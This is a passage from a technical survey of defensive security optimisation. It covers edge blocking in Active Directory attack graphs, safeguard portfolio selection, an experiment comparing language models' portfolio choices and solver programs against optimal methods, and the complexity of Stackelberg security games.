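Attack routes in Active Directory tend to be short. The developers of BloodHound, a tool that finds the shortest route to the Domain Admin account, speak of "six degrees of domain admin". Guo and colleagues prove that the problem is still *W[1]-hard* with the budget as the parameter, even when routes have a fixed maximum length. A fixed-parameter algorithm for it would also give one for finding a group of k mutual friends, and nobody has found such an algorithm.

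The graphs also look like trees, which is more useful. Administrators usually follow the organisation chart, so marketing forms one branch and human resources another. Exceptions, such as a human resources employee who needs data from a marketing computer, add a few extra edges. In a synthetic network with 500 computers, the attacker had more than one way forward at only 12 nodes, and never more than three.

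One of Guo and colleagues' algorithms therefore searches through the attacker's choices instead of the defender's. At each of those 12 nodes, the attacker can take one of at most three ways forward or give up, so there are at most 4^12, or about 17 million, combinations. For each combination, the algorithm assumes these are the attacker's best choices against the optimal defence. It keeps the chosen routes open and blocks any alternative that would be better for the attacker. This leaves a tree, on which the defender can spend the rest of the budget greedily and still get the best result.

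A second algorithm has a running time exponential in the budget and the number of possible entry points for the attacker. It picks an entry point and finds the attacker's shortest route from there. The defender must either block a step on that route or leave the entry point as dangerous as it is, so the algorithm tries each possibility.

Guo and colleagues tested their methods on a synthetic network of 5,997 nodes and 18,795 edges. The defender could block 10 edges, and the attacker entered at one of five random nodes. Each step had a 5% chance of failure. The table shows the attacker's average chance of success over ten trials.

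| Network | Optimal defence | Greedy defence | Trials in which greedy was optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.308 | 0.483 | 1 of 10 |
| Four nodes removed to eliminate cycles | 0.449 | 0.449 | 10 of 10 |
| No cycles, duplicate routes added | 0.465 | 0.566 | 6 of 10 |

Greedy selection has trouble with duplicate routes because blocking one has no effect until the defender blocks the other, as with the AI assistant's two filters.

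Exact solutions took about 5.5 seconds on the original network and less than a hundredth of a second on the networks without cycles. Only 339 of the 5,997 nodes could reach Domain Admin, and the program could discard the rest, so these times are less impressive than the size of the network suggests. When the problem grew to 20 blocks and 10 entry points, the exact method was too slow to run on the original network. That change raises one factor in its running time from 1,001 to about 10 million, and another factor is exponential in the budget.

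*Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (Guo, Ward and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to worst-case risk and to graphs with cycles. One of its algorithms covers the graph with small overlapping groups of nodes, arranged in a tree so that each group separates the part of the graph below it from the rest. To combine the parts, the algorithm needs to store only the budget spent below each group and the shortest distances that involve the group's members. Its tables stay manageable if the *tree width*, which is the size of the largest group minus one, is small.

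Their other method depends on the number of *non-splitting paths*, stretches on which each node has only one outgoing edge. It uses these stretches to shrink the graph considerably and then passes the result to an integer-programming solver. In experiments, their algorithms handled synthetic networks with tens of thousands of nodes.

The most recent account is Ngo's doctoral thesis, *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening*, posted in July 2026. Ngo (2026) notes that real Active Directory graphs commonly have hundreds of thousands of nodes and millions of edges. They also keep changing. When an administrator signs in to an ordinary computer, credentials can remain in the computer's memory, which opens a new route for an attacker until the session ends. A plan based on one snapshot therefore becomes less effective over time.

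Ngo adds decoys to the defender's options and proves that placing them is NP-hard when the attacker can see them. An integer program still finds good placements on very large graphs. For networks that change, Ngo groups similar snapshots and plans for a representative of each group, which gives nearly optimal results.

Administrators may also refuse to remove permissions that people need for their work. Ngo therefore designs a program that shows the administrator one attack path at a time and asks which of its edges to remove. Finding the plan that needs the fewest questions on average is #P-hard, so Ngo uses an exact algorithm on small cases and heuristics on larger ones.

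### Starting with every safeguard and removing some

*Heuristic Approach Towards Countermeasure Selection using Attack Graphs* (Stan, Bitton and colleagues, 2019) selects safeguards using A*, a standard search algorithm. Unlike greedy buying, the search starts with every safeguard and removes one at a time until the portfolio fits the budget. At each step, it continues from the portfolio with the lowest estimated final risk, which is the current risk plus an estimate of how much the remaining removals will add.

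To make this estimate, the program calculates the minimum number of safeguards it still has to remove, n, and adds up the n smallest increases in risk from single removals. A* finds the optimum if the estimate is never too high. Stan and colleagues argue that it never is, which is true if the risks of separate routes add up, as in their worked example. But the estimate can be too high for worst-case risk. If two removals each open a route at 0.4, the worst-case risk rises to 0.4, but the estimate would be 0.8.

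One test covered budgets from $10 to $2,100 on a network with five subnets, where most safeguards cost $10, $50, $300 or $1,000. The first $10 patched a web server. The choice of second patch depended on whether the attacker started inside or outside the network, and $30 paid for all three available patches. Removing the remaining risk required both the patches and a $300 product, so a budget of $300 reduced the risk no further than a budget of $30. A budget of $400 eliminated the risk from either attacker.

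### Language models as planners and programmers

Malacaria and Zhang tested whether language models can choose portfolios themselves. They used seven attack graphs based on real incidents and attack patterns.

| Scenario | Nodes | Steps | Routes | Safeguards | Correlation between risk and rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion from office IT into industrial systems | 6 | 6 | 2 | 5 | −0.87 |
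| Ransomware | 7 | 7 | 2 | 37 | −0.58 |
| Industrial control system attack | 15 | 18 | 12 | 16 | −0.73 |
| Software supply chain | 14 | 13 | 1 | 13 | −0.56 |
| Cloud abuse | 15 | 17 | 6 | 11 | −0.36 |
| Payment-card theft | 20 | 23 | 12 | 13 | −0.32 |
| Kubernetes, a platform for running software in containers | 30 | 38 | 44 | 17 | −0.27 |

The smallest graph had three budget levels and the others had four, making 27 cases. In each case, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok chose a portfolio. Malacaria and Zhang compared these with the optimum from the Khouzani method and with three simpler plans:

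- The greedy plan took safeguards in order of effectiveness and ignored the graph. It is cruder than the greedy algorithms described earlier, which recalculate the gain after each purchase.
- The coverage plan took the safeguards that act on the most steps and ignored how well they work.
- The poor plan was deliberately bad, although it had to spend at least 80% of the direct-cost budget.

The first of two quality measures was worst-case risk, calculated from the attack graph. The language models came close to the optimum on the first four graphs but fell clearly short on the larger ones. Claude's portfolios were the closest to the optimum. The comparison slightly disadvantages the models because they were given only high, medium and low ratings for each safeguard's effectiveness and the confidence in that estimate, while the solver used the corresponding numbers.

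For the second measure, a panel of language models rated the anonymous portfolios on a six-point scale from "very bad" to "excellent". The panel had one model from each of the same four families, including ChatGPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The optimum averaged 4.82, the four models' portfolios between 4.29 and 4.63, the coverage plan 3.91, the greedy plan 3.55 and the poor plan 1.76.

These ratings tracked the calculated risk reasonably well on small graphs but poorly on large ones. The last column of the scenario table shows how closely the two agreed, where −1 would mean that a lower risk always came with a higher rating. Among the four models' portfolios, Claude's had the lowest risk but also the lowest average rating. With a generous budget, the panel rated ChatGPT's portfolios at 4.71 and the optimum at 4.29, although the optimum has the lowest possible calculated risk.

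When Malacaria and Zhang labelled the poor plan "optimal", its average rating rose from 1.76 to 3.44, although its contents and calculated risk were unchanged. The label had a stronger effect when the instructions did not mention reducing risk. All figures in this table are language-model ratings.

| Instructions to the panel | Poor plan, anonymous | Poor plan, labelled "optimal" | True optimum, anonymous | Cases in which the labelled poor plan beat the true optimum |
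|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal ratings, judge risk reduction | 1.76 | 3.44 | 4.82 | 26% |
| Verbal ratings, risk reduction not mentioned | 2.17 | 4.40 | 4.59 | 43% |
| Numerical scores, risk reduction not mentioned | 3.32 | 5.30 | 4.74 | 71% |

The raters used the graph when they had it. Replacing the safeguards' familiar names with labels such as "control_1" and "control_2" made little difference. But when Malacaria and Zhang also removed the graph, the greedy plan's rating rose to 5.42, the highest of all. Without the routes, the raters could judge safeguards only by their individual effectiveness.

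In another experiment, the models wrote programs to solve the problem instead of choosing portfolios directly. Malacaria and Zhang ran the programs on 36 random graphs with 10 to 90 nodes and 5 to 45 safeguards, where the defender could afford half the safeguards. They measured risk and running time, so these results do not depend on ratings. Each program had 1,500 seconds per graph.

Every program that finished found a portfolio with the lowest possible risk. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok wrote integer programs based on logarithms, but without the dual that makes the Khouzani method efficient. On the largest graphs, Claude's and Grok's programs had median running times about eight times that method's. Gemini's branch-and-bound search, which calculates shortest paths with Dijkstra's algorithm, timed out on seven graphs.

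Newer models have replaced all of these, so the exact gaps may no longer apply. The experiments still suggest that a defender should ask a language model to write or run a solver rather than choose a portfolio by judgement. A solver's output is also easier to check, because anyone can recalculate a portfolio's risk with a shortest-path algorithm.

### Does worst-case hardness matter in practice?

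For many defenders, NP-hardness is no obstacle. The Kubernetes scenario has the largest of the seven graphs, but its 17 safeguards allow only 131,072 portfolios. A laptop can check them all in seconds, using one shortest-path calculation for each. Only the ransomware scenario has too many safeguards for this, but the Khouzani method also solves it in seconds.

Each of these successes depends on some part of the problem staying small. The Khouzani method handled graphs with 20,000 nodes but only 37 safeguards. The Active Directory algorithms handled many more possible purchases, but each purchase blocked only one edge in a graph that was nearly a tree. Neither set of experiments combined a large graph with hundreds of safeguards that each act in many places.

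A simple graph may not make the problem easier to solve when one safeguard can block several routes. In the hitting-set construction, each route can be a separate two-step path from the start to the target. The graph then has a treewidth of 2, but finding the smallest set of safeguards that blocks every route is still NP-hard. An organisation choosing among hundreds of software updates and access policies may face the same difficulty even if its network has a simple structure.

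The size of an instance also doesn't reliably predict how hard it is to solve. In Malacaria and Zhang's experiment, ChatGPT's program timed out on one graph with 70 nodes but finished all eight graphs with 80 or 90 nodes. A solver that is fast on a defender's current network may therefore be slow after the network changes.

Planning usually takes more than one calculation. If each run takes four minutes, comparing 100 budgets one after another takes almost seven hours. Allowing for uncertain inputs adds more computation. One of Zhang and Malacaria's methods took a median of ten minutes on graphs with only 1,000 nodes when it considered 100 sets of estimates at once. In Active Directory, new logins and administrators' refusals can require a new plan before the old one is in place. A defender in that position may do better to stop the solver after a minute, use the best portfolio found so far,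 and check the bound to see how much a longer run could gain.

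## Committing to a randomised defence: Stackelberg security games

A portfolio of safeguards stays fixed once bought, but some defences can move. Guards can patrol a different terminal each day, and a review team can switch between queues. A defender with too few of these mobile defences to protect every target can assign them at random, so that even an attacker who has studied the plan knows only how likely each target is to be protected.

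In a *Stackelberg security game*, the defender first commits to a *mixed strategy*, which picks among complete allocations at random with fixed probabilities. The attacker observes this strategy and then responds. The best-known uses are in aviation. Yin, Korzhyk and colleagues (2010), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, name two: the ARMOR program, which Los Angeles International Airport has used since 2007, and the IRIS program of the US Federal Air Marshals.

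### Why it helps to commit first

Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr (2010) use a small game to show the value of commitment in *Complexity of Computing Optimal Stackelberg Strategies in Security Resource Allocation Games*. The leader chooses a row, the follower chooses a column, and each cell lists the leader's payoff first.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **D** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If both players move at the same time, the leader should choose U, which gives the leader 1 more than D in either column. The follower can work this out and chooses L, so the leader gets 2. The pair (U, L) is the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

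Now suppose the leader can commit to D before the follower moves. The follower's best response is R, and the leader gets 3. The leader does better by committing to toss a fair coin between U and D. Both columns then give the follower an expected payoff of 0.5. If the follower chooses R, the leader gets 4 half the time and 3 the other half, or 3.5 on average.

This result depends on the follower breaking a tie in the leader's favour. The leader can avoid the tie by playing D 51% of the time, which makes R strictly better for the follower and still gives the leader 3.49. The leader can get as close to the original result as they like in this way, so researchers assume that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour.

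Commitment can also make the computation easier. For a two-player game with a complete table of payoffs, a program can find the best commitment in polynomial time. Finding a Nash equilibrium of such a game is *PPAD-complete*, which means an equilibrium always exists but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly.

### Targets, resources and coverage

A security game has a set of targets and a set of defensive resources, such as guards or review teams. The attacker chooses one target. Each player's payoff depends on which target is attacked and whether a resource covers it. Covering the attacked target always raises the defender's payoff and lowers the attacker's.

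The *marginal coverage* c_t is the probability that the mixed strategy covers target t. The defender's expected payoff from an attack on t is

$$U_d(t,c)=c_t\,U_d^{\mathrm{cov}}(t)+(1-c_t)\,U_d^{\mathrm{unc}}(t)$$

where the two terms on the right contain the payoffs for a covered and an uncovered target. The attacker's expected payoff U_a(t, c) has the same form. Two mixed strategies with the same marginal coverage are therefore equally good, even if they use different allocations.

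The usual solution is a *strong Stackelberg equilibrium*. It has three conditions:

1. The attacker chooses a target with the highest expected payoff, given the defender's plan.
2. If several targets tie, the attacker chooses the one that is best for the defender.
3. The defender chooses the plan that gives the best result when the attacker responds in this way.

For example, suppose a company has one review team and three channels that an attacker could use. If the attacker uses an unprotected channel, the company loses 10, 6 or 3, depending on the channel, and the attacker gains the same amount. An attack on a protected channel causes no loss.

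If the team always watches the first channel, the attacker uses the second, and the company loses 6. Any other fixed assignment leaves the first channel open and loses 10. A randomised plan can do better by making the first two channels equally attractive. This requires

$$10(1-c_1)=6(1-c_2),\qquad c_1+c_2=1$$

which gives c₁ = 0.625 and c₂ = 0.375. The expected loss is then 3.75 on either channel. The third channel needs no coverage because an attack there costs only 3.

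In this example the attacker's gain equals the defender's loss, so the game is *zero-sum*. In such games, randomising can help, but committing first makes no further difference. As *Where to Hide the Traps* (2026) notes, the minimax theorem gives the game the same value whichever player chooses a mixed strategy first. Commitment matters when the two players value the targets differently.

### One linear program per target

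The attacker has only n possible responses, one for each target, so an algorithm can try them all. For each target t*, it solves a linear program that finds the best plan for the defender among those that make t* the attacker's best choice. It then keeps the best of the n plans.

Suppose the attacker still gains 10, 6 or 3 from the three channels, but the company now loses only 2 from a breach of the second channel. The three programs give these results.

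| Target the attacker should choose | Best coverage | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 | 0.625, 0.375, 0 | 3.75 |
| Channel 2 | 0.625, 0.375, 0 | 1.25 |
| Channel 3 | Impossible | – |

To make the third channel the attacker's best choice, the defender would have to cover the first with probability at least 0.7 and the second with probability at least 0.5, which would take more than one team. The second program gives the lowest loss, with the same coverage as the first program. The attacker expects 3.75 from either channel and is assumed to choose the one that is better for the defender. A company that does not want to rely on this assumption can cover the first two channels with probabilities 0.626 and 0.374, which makes the second slightly more attractive to the attacker and raises the loss only to 1.252.

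The original version of this method, published by Conitzer and Sandholm in 2006, has one variable for the probability of each complete allocation. That works for one team and three channels, but assigning 10 identical resources to 100 targets would require more than 17 trillion variables.

Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr use a much smaller program for the case where each resource covers one target. Its variables c_{ω,t} are the probabilities that resource ω goes to target t. For each t*, the program is

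$$\begin{aligned}\max\ & U_d(t^*,c)\\ \text{subject to}\ & c_t=\textstyle\sum_{\omega}c_{\omega,t}\le 1 &&\text{for every target } t\\ & \textstyle\sum_{t}c_{\omega,t}\le 1 &&\text{for every resource } \omega\\ & U_a(t,c)\le U_a(t^*,c) &&\text{for every target } t\end{aligned}$$

with every c_{ω,t} between 0 and 1. If a resource cannot protect a particular target, the program leaves out that variable. Ten resources and 100 targets now need at most 1,000 variables instead of 17 trillion.

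### Turning probabilities into allocations

The small program returns probabilities for each resource separately, but the defender has to send all the resources somewhere at once. Suppose the program gives these probabilities for two review teams, where team B is not qualified to watch the first channel:

| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Team B | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

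The plan should cover the second channel with probability 0.9. If each team drew its channel independently, both would go to the same channel 26% of the time, and the coverage of the second channel would be only 0.72. The teams need a joint plan that never sends them to the same place:

| Team A | Team B | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 | Channel 2 | 0.4 |
| Channel 1 | Channel 3 | 0.1 |
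| Channel 2 | Channel 3 | 0.3 |
| Channel 3 | Channel 2 | 0.2 |

These four allocations produce exactly the probabilities in the first table. The *Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem* guarantees that such a plan exists whenever no row or column of the table adds up to more than 1. The row limit means that no resource is in two places at once, and the column limit means that no target needs more than full coverage. The linear program already enforces both limits.

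A program can build the plan one allocation at a time. It picks an allocation that includes every team and channel that has no slack left, and gives it as much probability as possible without making the rest of the table impossible to carry out. It then subtracts that probability from the table and repeats. For m resources and n targets, the number of allocations in the plan grows at most with the square of m + n.

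The best plan therefore takes polynomial time to compute, even if the resources differ in which targets they can protect. Randomising makes this possible in much the same way that divisible spending made choosing a portfolio easier, because a defender who can't split a team can still send it to a channel with probability one half.

### When one resource covers several targets

A *schedule* is a set of targets that one resource can protect together, such as the two flights an air marshal takes out and back. Replacing individual targets with schedules in the small program can produce protection probabilities higher than the resources can provide.

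Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr give an example with four targets and two resources. The targets can be read as two outbound flights, O1 and O2, and two return flights, R1 and R2, and the resources as two air marshals. The first marshal can fly O1 and R1, or O2 and R2. The second can fly O1 and R2, or O2 and R1. If each marshal takes each of their two tours half the time, each marshal is on any given flight with probability 0.5. The program adds the two marshals' probabilities and reports full coverage for all four flights.

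In reality the two tours always have one flight in common:

| First marshal | Second marshal | Flight without a marshal |
|---|---|---|
| O1, R1 | O1, R2 | O2 |
| O1, R1 | O2, R1 | R2 |
| O2, R2 | O1, R2 | R1 |
| O2, R2 | O2, R1 | O1 |

Two marshals can cover at most three flights. Using all four combinations equally often covers each flight with probability 0.75, which is the most any plan can guarantee for the least protected flight.

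Finding the best plan is NP-hard when resources differ, even if every schedule contains only two targets, so a better linear program is unlikely to solve the problem in general. Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr classify the main cases as follows. In the second column of results, the targets form two groups and each schedule contains one target from each, as with outbound and return flights.

| Resources | One target per schedule | At most two, from separate groups | At most two, any pairs | Three or more |
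|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | P | P | P | NP-hard |
| Different | P | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |

Here P means that an algorithm finds the optimal plan in polynomial time. All the hardness results hold even for zero-sum games, so they do not depend on the players' goals being only partly opposed.

The proof for schedules of three is a short reduction from *exact 3-cover*, the NP-hard problem of deciding whether a collection of three-element sets contains some that cover every element exactly once. Each element becomes a target and each set becomes a schedule. If there are 3k elements, the defender has k identical resources. The defender gets 1 if the attacked target is covered and 0 otherwise, and the attacker's payoffs are the reverse.

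The defender can guarantee a payoff of 1 only by covering every target with certainty. Every allocation in the plan must then cover all 3k targets, and k schedules of three targets each can do this only if they do not overlap. Such an allocation is an exact cover, so computing the value of the game also determines whether an exact cover exists.

For example, suppose there are six targets, two resources and the schedules {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {4, 5, 6}. The first and last schedules cover every target, so the defender can guarantee 1. If {1, 5, 6} replaces the last schedule, any two schedules overlap and miss target 2, 4 or 6. No randomisation can then guarantee 1, and choosing each of the three pairs with equal probability guarantees 2/3.

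The problem is still easy when resources are identical and each schedule contains two targets, but the small program can fail here too. If six targets form two triangles and each side of a triangle is a schedule, three resources can cover at most five targets, yet the program's solution covers all six. Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr therefore return to the program with one variable per allocation and solve its dual, which has only n + 1 variables but one constraint for each allocation. An algorithm can solve such a program without listing the constraints if it can quickly find one that a proposed solution violates. Here, that means finding the most valuable set of targets that the resources can cover in pairs, a variant of the *matching* problem that can be solved in polynomial time.

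### Solving the game means solving the defender's best response

The same idea applies beyond pairs. Xu (2016), in *The Mysteries of Security Games*, describes a security game by which sets of targets the defender can cover at once. In the *defender's best-response problem*, each target has a weight of zero or more, and the defender must find the allocation that covers the greatest total weight. This problem has no strategic attacker, because the weights already reflect how likely each attack is and how much the defender would gain by covering the target.

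Xu proves that, for any such collection, all the zero-sum games are solvable in polynomial time if and only if the best-response problem is. The same equivalence holds for computing strong Stackelberg equilibria and the Nash equilibria that are best or worst for the defender.

One direction of the proof uses the dual program. In practice, a solver would usually start with a short list of allocations and add to it. Suppose the list for the three-channel game with losses of 10, 6 and 3 contains only "watch channel 1". The attacker uses channel 2, so the solver adds the defender's best response, "watch channel 2". With both, the defender's best mix is to watch channel 1 with probability 0.625 and channel 2 with probability 0.375. The attacker's best reply is to use channel 1 with probability 0.375 and channel 2 with probability 0.625, which gives each a weight (probability times loss) of 3.75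 and channel 3 a weight of zero. No allocation covers more than 3.75, so the plan is optimal. Xu shows that an optimal plan never needs more than n + 1 allocations for n targets.

The other direction is more surprising, since a method for solving games might have avoided the best-response problem. Suppose we want to know whether any plan can cover each target i with probability at least x_i. We can build a zero-sum game in which the defender gets 1 − x_i if target i is covered when attacked and −x_i if it is not. If a plan covers target i with probability y_i, the expected payoff from an attack there is y_i − x_i, so the defender can guarantee at least zero exactly when some plan has y_i ≥ x_i for every target. A fast method for solving these games therefore also tests whether given coverage levels can be met, and by a standard result in optimisation, such a test gives a fast method for finding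 the allocation with the greatest weight.

The difficulty of a security game thus comes from what the resources can cover together. Xu's examples include several real applications:

| Application | What the defender can do | Best-response problem | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport checkpoints | Send each resource to any one target | Pick the largest weights | Easy |
| Police tied to local areas | Send each resource to one target from its own list | Matching | Easy |
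| Patrol boats protecting ferries | Move each boat between nearby points over time | Minimum-cost flow | Easy |
| Air marshals | Assign each marshal to several connecting flights | Maximum coverage | NP-hard in general |
| Passenger screening | Combine several tools to screen each passenger | Packing | NP-hard in general |

*A Polynomial Time Algorithm for Spatio-Temporal Security Games* shows that the defender can also find an optimal plan in polynomial time when patrols and targets both move along a line.

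Xu's equivalence concerns all possible payoffs for a given collection of allocations, so a game with unusually simple payoffs can still be easy to solve when the best-response problem is hard. It also assumes that the attacker picks a single target rather than a route through a network.

### Does the attacker observe the plan?

In the Stackelberg model, the attacker knows the probabilities but not the allocation for the day of the attack. An attacker who watches a terminal for weeks might learn how often guards visit it but not where they will be tomorrow.

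If the day's allocation leaks, randomising can be worse than a fixed plan. In the zero-sum example, the team watches the first channel 62.5% of the time, and an informed attacker would then use the second and cause a loss of 6. The rest of the time, the attacker would use the first and cause a loss of 10. The average loss would be 7.5, compared with 6 if the team always watched the first channel. The company therefore has to keep the daily draw secret, even if it publishes the probabilities.

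The attacker may also know less than the model assumes. Xu points out that many attackers do little surveillance, that plainclothes police are hard to observe, and that malware typically does not analyse a system's past behaviour. If the attacker cannot observe the defender's plan, the two players in effect move at the same time, and Nash equilibrium is the more natural solution.

*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011), an extended version of the 2010 paper, proves that an optimal Stackelberg plan is often also a Nash equilibrium plan. This is true of every optimal Stackelberg plan if a resource that can cover a set of targets can also cover any subset of it. The defender can then use the same plan whether or not the attacker is watching.

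This is because both kinds of plan keep the attacker's best expected payoff as low as possible. For simultaneous moves, this follows from translating the game into a zero-sum game. For the Stackelberg case, suppose a plan left the attacker's best payoff higher than necessary. The defender could then increase coverage on all the targets that tie for the attacker's first choice, without making any other target more attractive. The attacker would still choose one of those targets, which would now be better covered, so the original plan was not optimal.

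If the company loses only 2 from a breach of the second channel in the three-channel game, the best coverage in both models is 0.625 on the first channel and 0.375 on the second, but the expected losses differ. Under the tie-breaking rule, an attacker who observes the plan uses the second channel, and the company's expected loss is 1.25. In the Nash equilibrium, the attacker uses the first channel one time in six, which leaves the company with no reason to move its team, and the expected loss is 1.67.

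The equivalence can fail if the defender must use complete schedules. In an example by Korzhyk and colleagues, a single resource covers either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4.

| Target | Defender's payoff if covered / uncovered | Attacker's payoff if covered / uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 / 9 | 2 / 5 |
| 2 | −2 / −3 | 3 / 4 |
| 3 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 |
| 4 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 |

The defender wants the attacker to choose target 1, but covering the first pair too often makes target 2 more attractive. If the attacker can see the plan, the defender does best by covering each pair half the time. The attacker then gets 3.5 from either of the first two targets and chooses target 1, and the defender gets 9.5. If the attacker can't see the plan, covering the last two targets achieves nothing, because the attacker would never choose them. The defender's only equilibrium plan is then to cover the first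 pair all the time, so the attacker chooses target 2 and the defender gets −2.

The Los Angeles airport game meets the condition because each resource covers a single target. The air marshal game does not naturally meet it, because marshals have to complete their tours. But in experiments with games that did not meet the condition, Korzhyk and colleagues found that the Stackelberg plan was almost always also a Nash plan. *Security Games* (Korzhyk, 2013) gives an iterative algorithm for defenders who do not know whether the attacker can observe them.

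When an attacker can strike several targets at once, the defender's best commitment differs from its Nash equilibrium strategy in a relatively large number of games. Korzhyk's thesis also proves that finding the best commitment becomes NP-hard, while an algorithm can still find a Nash equilibrium in polynomial time. In games with a complete payoff table, by contrast, finding the best commitment is the easier problem.

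### Several types of attacker

To plan against an observant attacker, the defender has to know what the attacker wants, but different attackers often want different things. A thief might go for customer data and a saboteur for the control system. A *Bayesian* security game includes several types of attacker, each with its own payoffs and a known probability of appearing. The defender chooses one plan without knowing which type will come.

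With several types of attacker, the method that solved one linear program per target must solve one for every combination of the types' responses. For 10 targets and 8 types, that is 100 million programs. Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues (2008) developed an exact algorithm for these games in *Playing Games for Security*.

Li, Conitzer and Korzhyk (2016), in *Catcher-Evader Games*, prove that finding the best commitment is strongly NP-hard even if each resource covers one target and each attacker strikes only one. Unlike knapsack, the problem therefore stays hard when all the numbers are small. With only one type of attacker, this version can be solved in polynomial time.

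The proof is a reduction from SAT. For a formula with v variables and m clauses, the defender has v resources, and each variable has two targets, one for the variable and one for its negation. Covering a target with certainty makes that literal false, and leaving it completely uncovered makes it true. There are also two special targets, a bonus target that is worth 1 to the defender when attacked and a punishment target that is ruinous. Three groups of equally likely attacker types check that the plan represents a valid solution:

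- Each of 2v *counting types* is interested in one literal's target and the bonus target. It attacks the bonus target only if the literal's target is covered with certainty.
- Each of v *paired types* is interested in a variable's two targets and attacks the punishment target if both have any coverage.
- Each of m *clause types* is interested in the targets for one clause and attacks the punishment target if all of them have any coverage.

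The defender can earn v/(3v + m) only if v counting types attack the bonus target. This requires covering v targets with certainty, which uses all the defender's resources. To avoid the punishment target, the defender must cover exactly one target for each variable and leave at least one literal in every clause true. Such a plan exists exactly when the formula has a solution.

Later work still relies on general-purpose solvers for exact answers. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (2026) uses a mixed-integer program to compute the defence against several attacker types that may strike different numbers of targets.

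### An open problem

If attackers can't observe the plan, the corresponding solution is a *Bayes–Nash equilibrium*, in which the defender's plan is a best response to all the types together and each type's attack is a best response to the plan. *Open problem* (Conitzer, 2026) asks whether an algorithm can always find one in polynomial time when every resource can cover any single target. Conitzer wrote the question for a research programme in 2015 and posted it again in October 2026.

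Li and colleagues' algorithm seems fast. It starts with no defensive resources, so each type of attacker chooses its favourite target. It then gradually increases the defender's resources and adjusts both sides' strategies to keep the game in equilibrium, using network-flow calculations to redistribute the attacks. Each round takes polynomial time, and the experiments needed only a few rounds. The best upper bound they could prove on the number of rounds is exponential, but they found no family of games that needs that many.

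The players may calculate different equilibria. Li and colleagues give a proof that the equilibria are *interchangeable*, so any equilibrium plan for the defender works with any equilibrium strategy for the attackers. Conitzer wrote more cautiously in 2026 that this appears to hold in generic games, meaning those without coincidental ties, citing a paper by ChatGPT-6 Astra.

Conitzer also tried the main problem on an earlier model, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and reports in the blog post *More on AI and math* that it suggested approaches and handled some special cases but did not solve the problem. In the same post, Conitzer posed a problem about designing economic mechanisms, whose main variant has since been solved, according to an update. No solution to the security-game problem appears to have been published by early December 2026. A positive answer might need only a better analysis of Li and colleagues'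 existing algorithm, while a negative one would have to show that no fast algorithm is likely to exist.

### How close simple plans come

Korzhyk and colleagues note that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can find even a good approximate solution to Bayesian Stackelberg games in general. Simple methods can still work well in more restricted games.

Jalota, Ostrovsky and Pavone (2024), in *When Simple is Near Optimal in Security Games*, study an authority that sends R inspectors to different locations and fines people for breaking the rules. The authority wants either to prevent as much harm or to collect as much revenue as possible. Finding the best plan is NP-hard for both goals when each location has several types of people, who differ in how much they gain from cheating, but greedy algorithms guarantee at least half the best result. With one extra inspector, these algorithms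 do at least as well as the best plan for R inspectors.

The argument for harm prevention resembles the one for knapsack. The benefit at a location rises in steps as inspection becomes more likely, because each group stops cheating once the expected penalty outweighs its gain. The proof replaces each location's steps with a curve that is never lower and has diminishing returns. Assigning inspectors greedily is optimal for these curves and leaves at most one location between two steps. Completing that step takes at most one extra inspector, since one inspector can check a location all the time. Without the extra inspector, the authority can compare a plan that omits the unfinished step with one that concentrates on that location. The better plan achieves at least half the best possible benefit.

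In a case study of parking at Stanford University, Jalota and colleagues calculated that their algorithms would increase permit earnings by more than $300,000 a year, or about 2%, compared with the existing enforcement policy.

The guarantee is much stronger than the one for SATURATE, which might need four times the original budget. But the people in this model decide only whether to cheat, so inspecting one car park more often does not send its drivers to another. An attacker who can choose among all the targets will move to wherever coverage is weakest, so the guarantee for one extra guard or reviewer does not extend to the games with several attacker types.

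## Games in which components depend on one another

The security games described so far assume that targets are independent. The payoff from an attack depends only on which target the attacker hits and whether the defender covered it, and the payoffs from several targets add up. Clanin and Bhattacharya (2022) explain in *Additive Security Games* that this property, called *additivity*, lets algorithms work with the marginal coverage of each target instead of a list of every allocation. This keeps the standard linear programs small.

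When utilities are not additive, finding an equilibrium is NP-hard in general. *Security Game with Non-additive Utilities and Multiple Attacker Resources* (2017) proves that a zero-sum game of this kind can be solved in polynomial time if and only if the defender's best-response problem can. Xu showed a similar result for attackers who pick a single target.

In real systems, components often depend on one another. An attacker may have to pass through some components to reach others, and damage to one component may spread to its neighbours. The components may also belong to different owners, in which case no single defender chooses the plan.

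### Routes past hidden sensors

When an attacker can see where the defender has placed sensors, as in the version of Lin and colleagues' game described earlier, a shortest-path calculation finds the attacker's best routes. A program can therefore evaluate any proposed placement quickly, but choosing the placement is NP-hard.

This changes if the defender chooses the placement at random and keeps it secret. In Lin and colleagues' example, the attacker passes through two stages and takes either the upper or the lower branch at each. The defender tosses one coin and puts perfect sensors on both lower branches if it lands heads, or on both upper branches if it lands tails.

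| Route | Chance of success on heads | Chance of success on tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper, then upper | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Upper, then lower | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower, then upper | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower, then lower | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The shortest-path method requires a fixed chance of success for each branch, so that the chances along a route multiply to the route's true chance of success. No such numbers exist here. The chances for the two upper branches would have to multiply to 0.5, and so would those for the two lower branches, so all four would have to be positive. A route that takes an upper branch and then a lower one would then also have a positive chance, but its true chance is zero.

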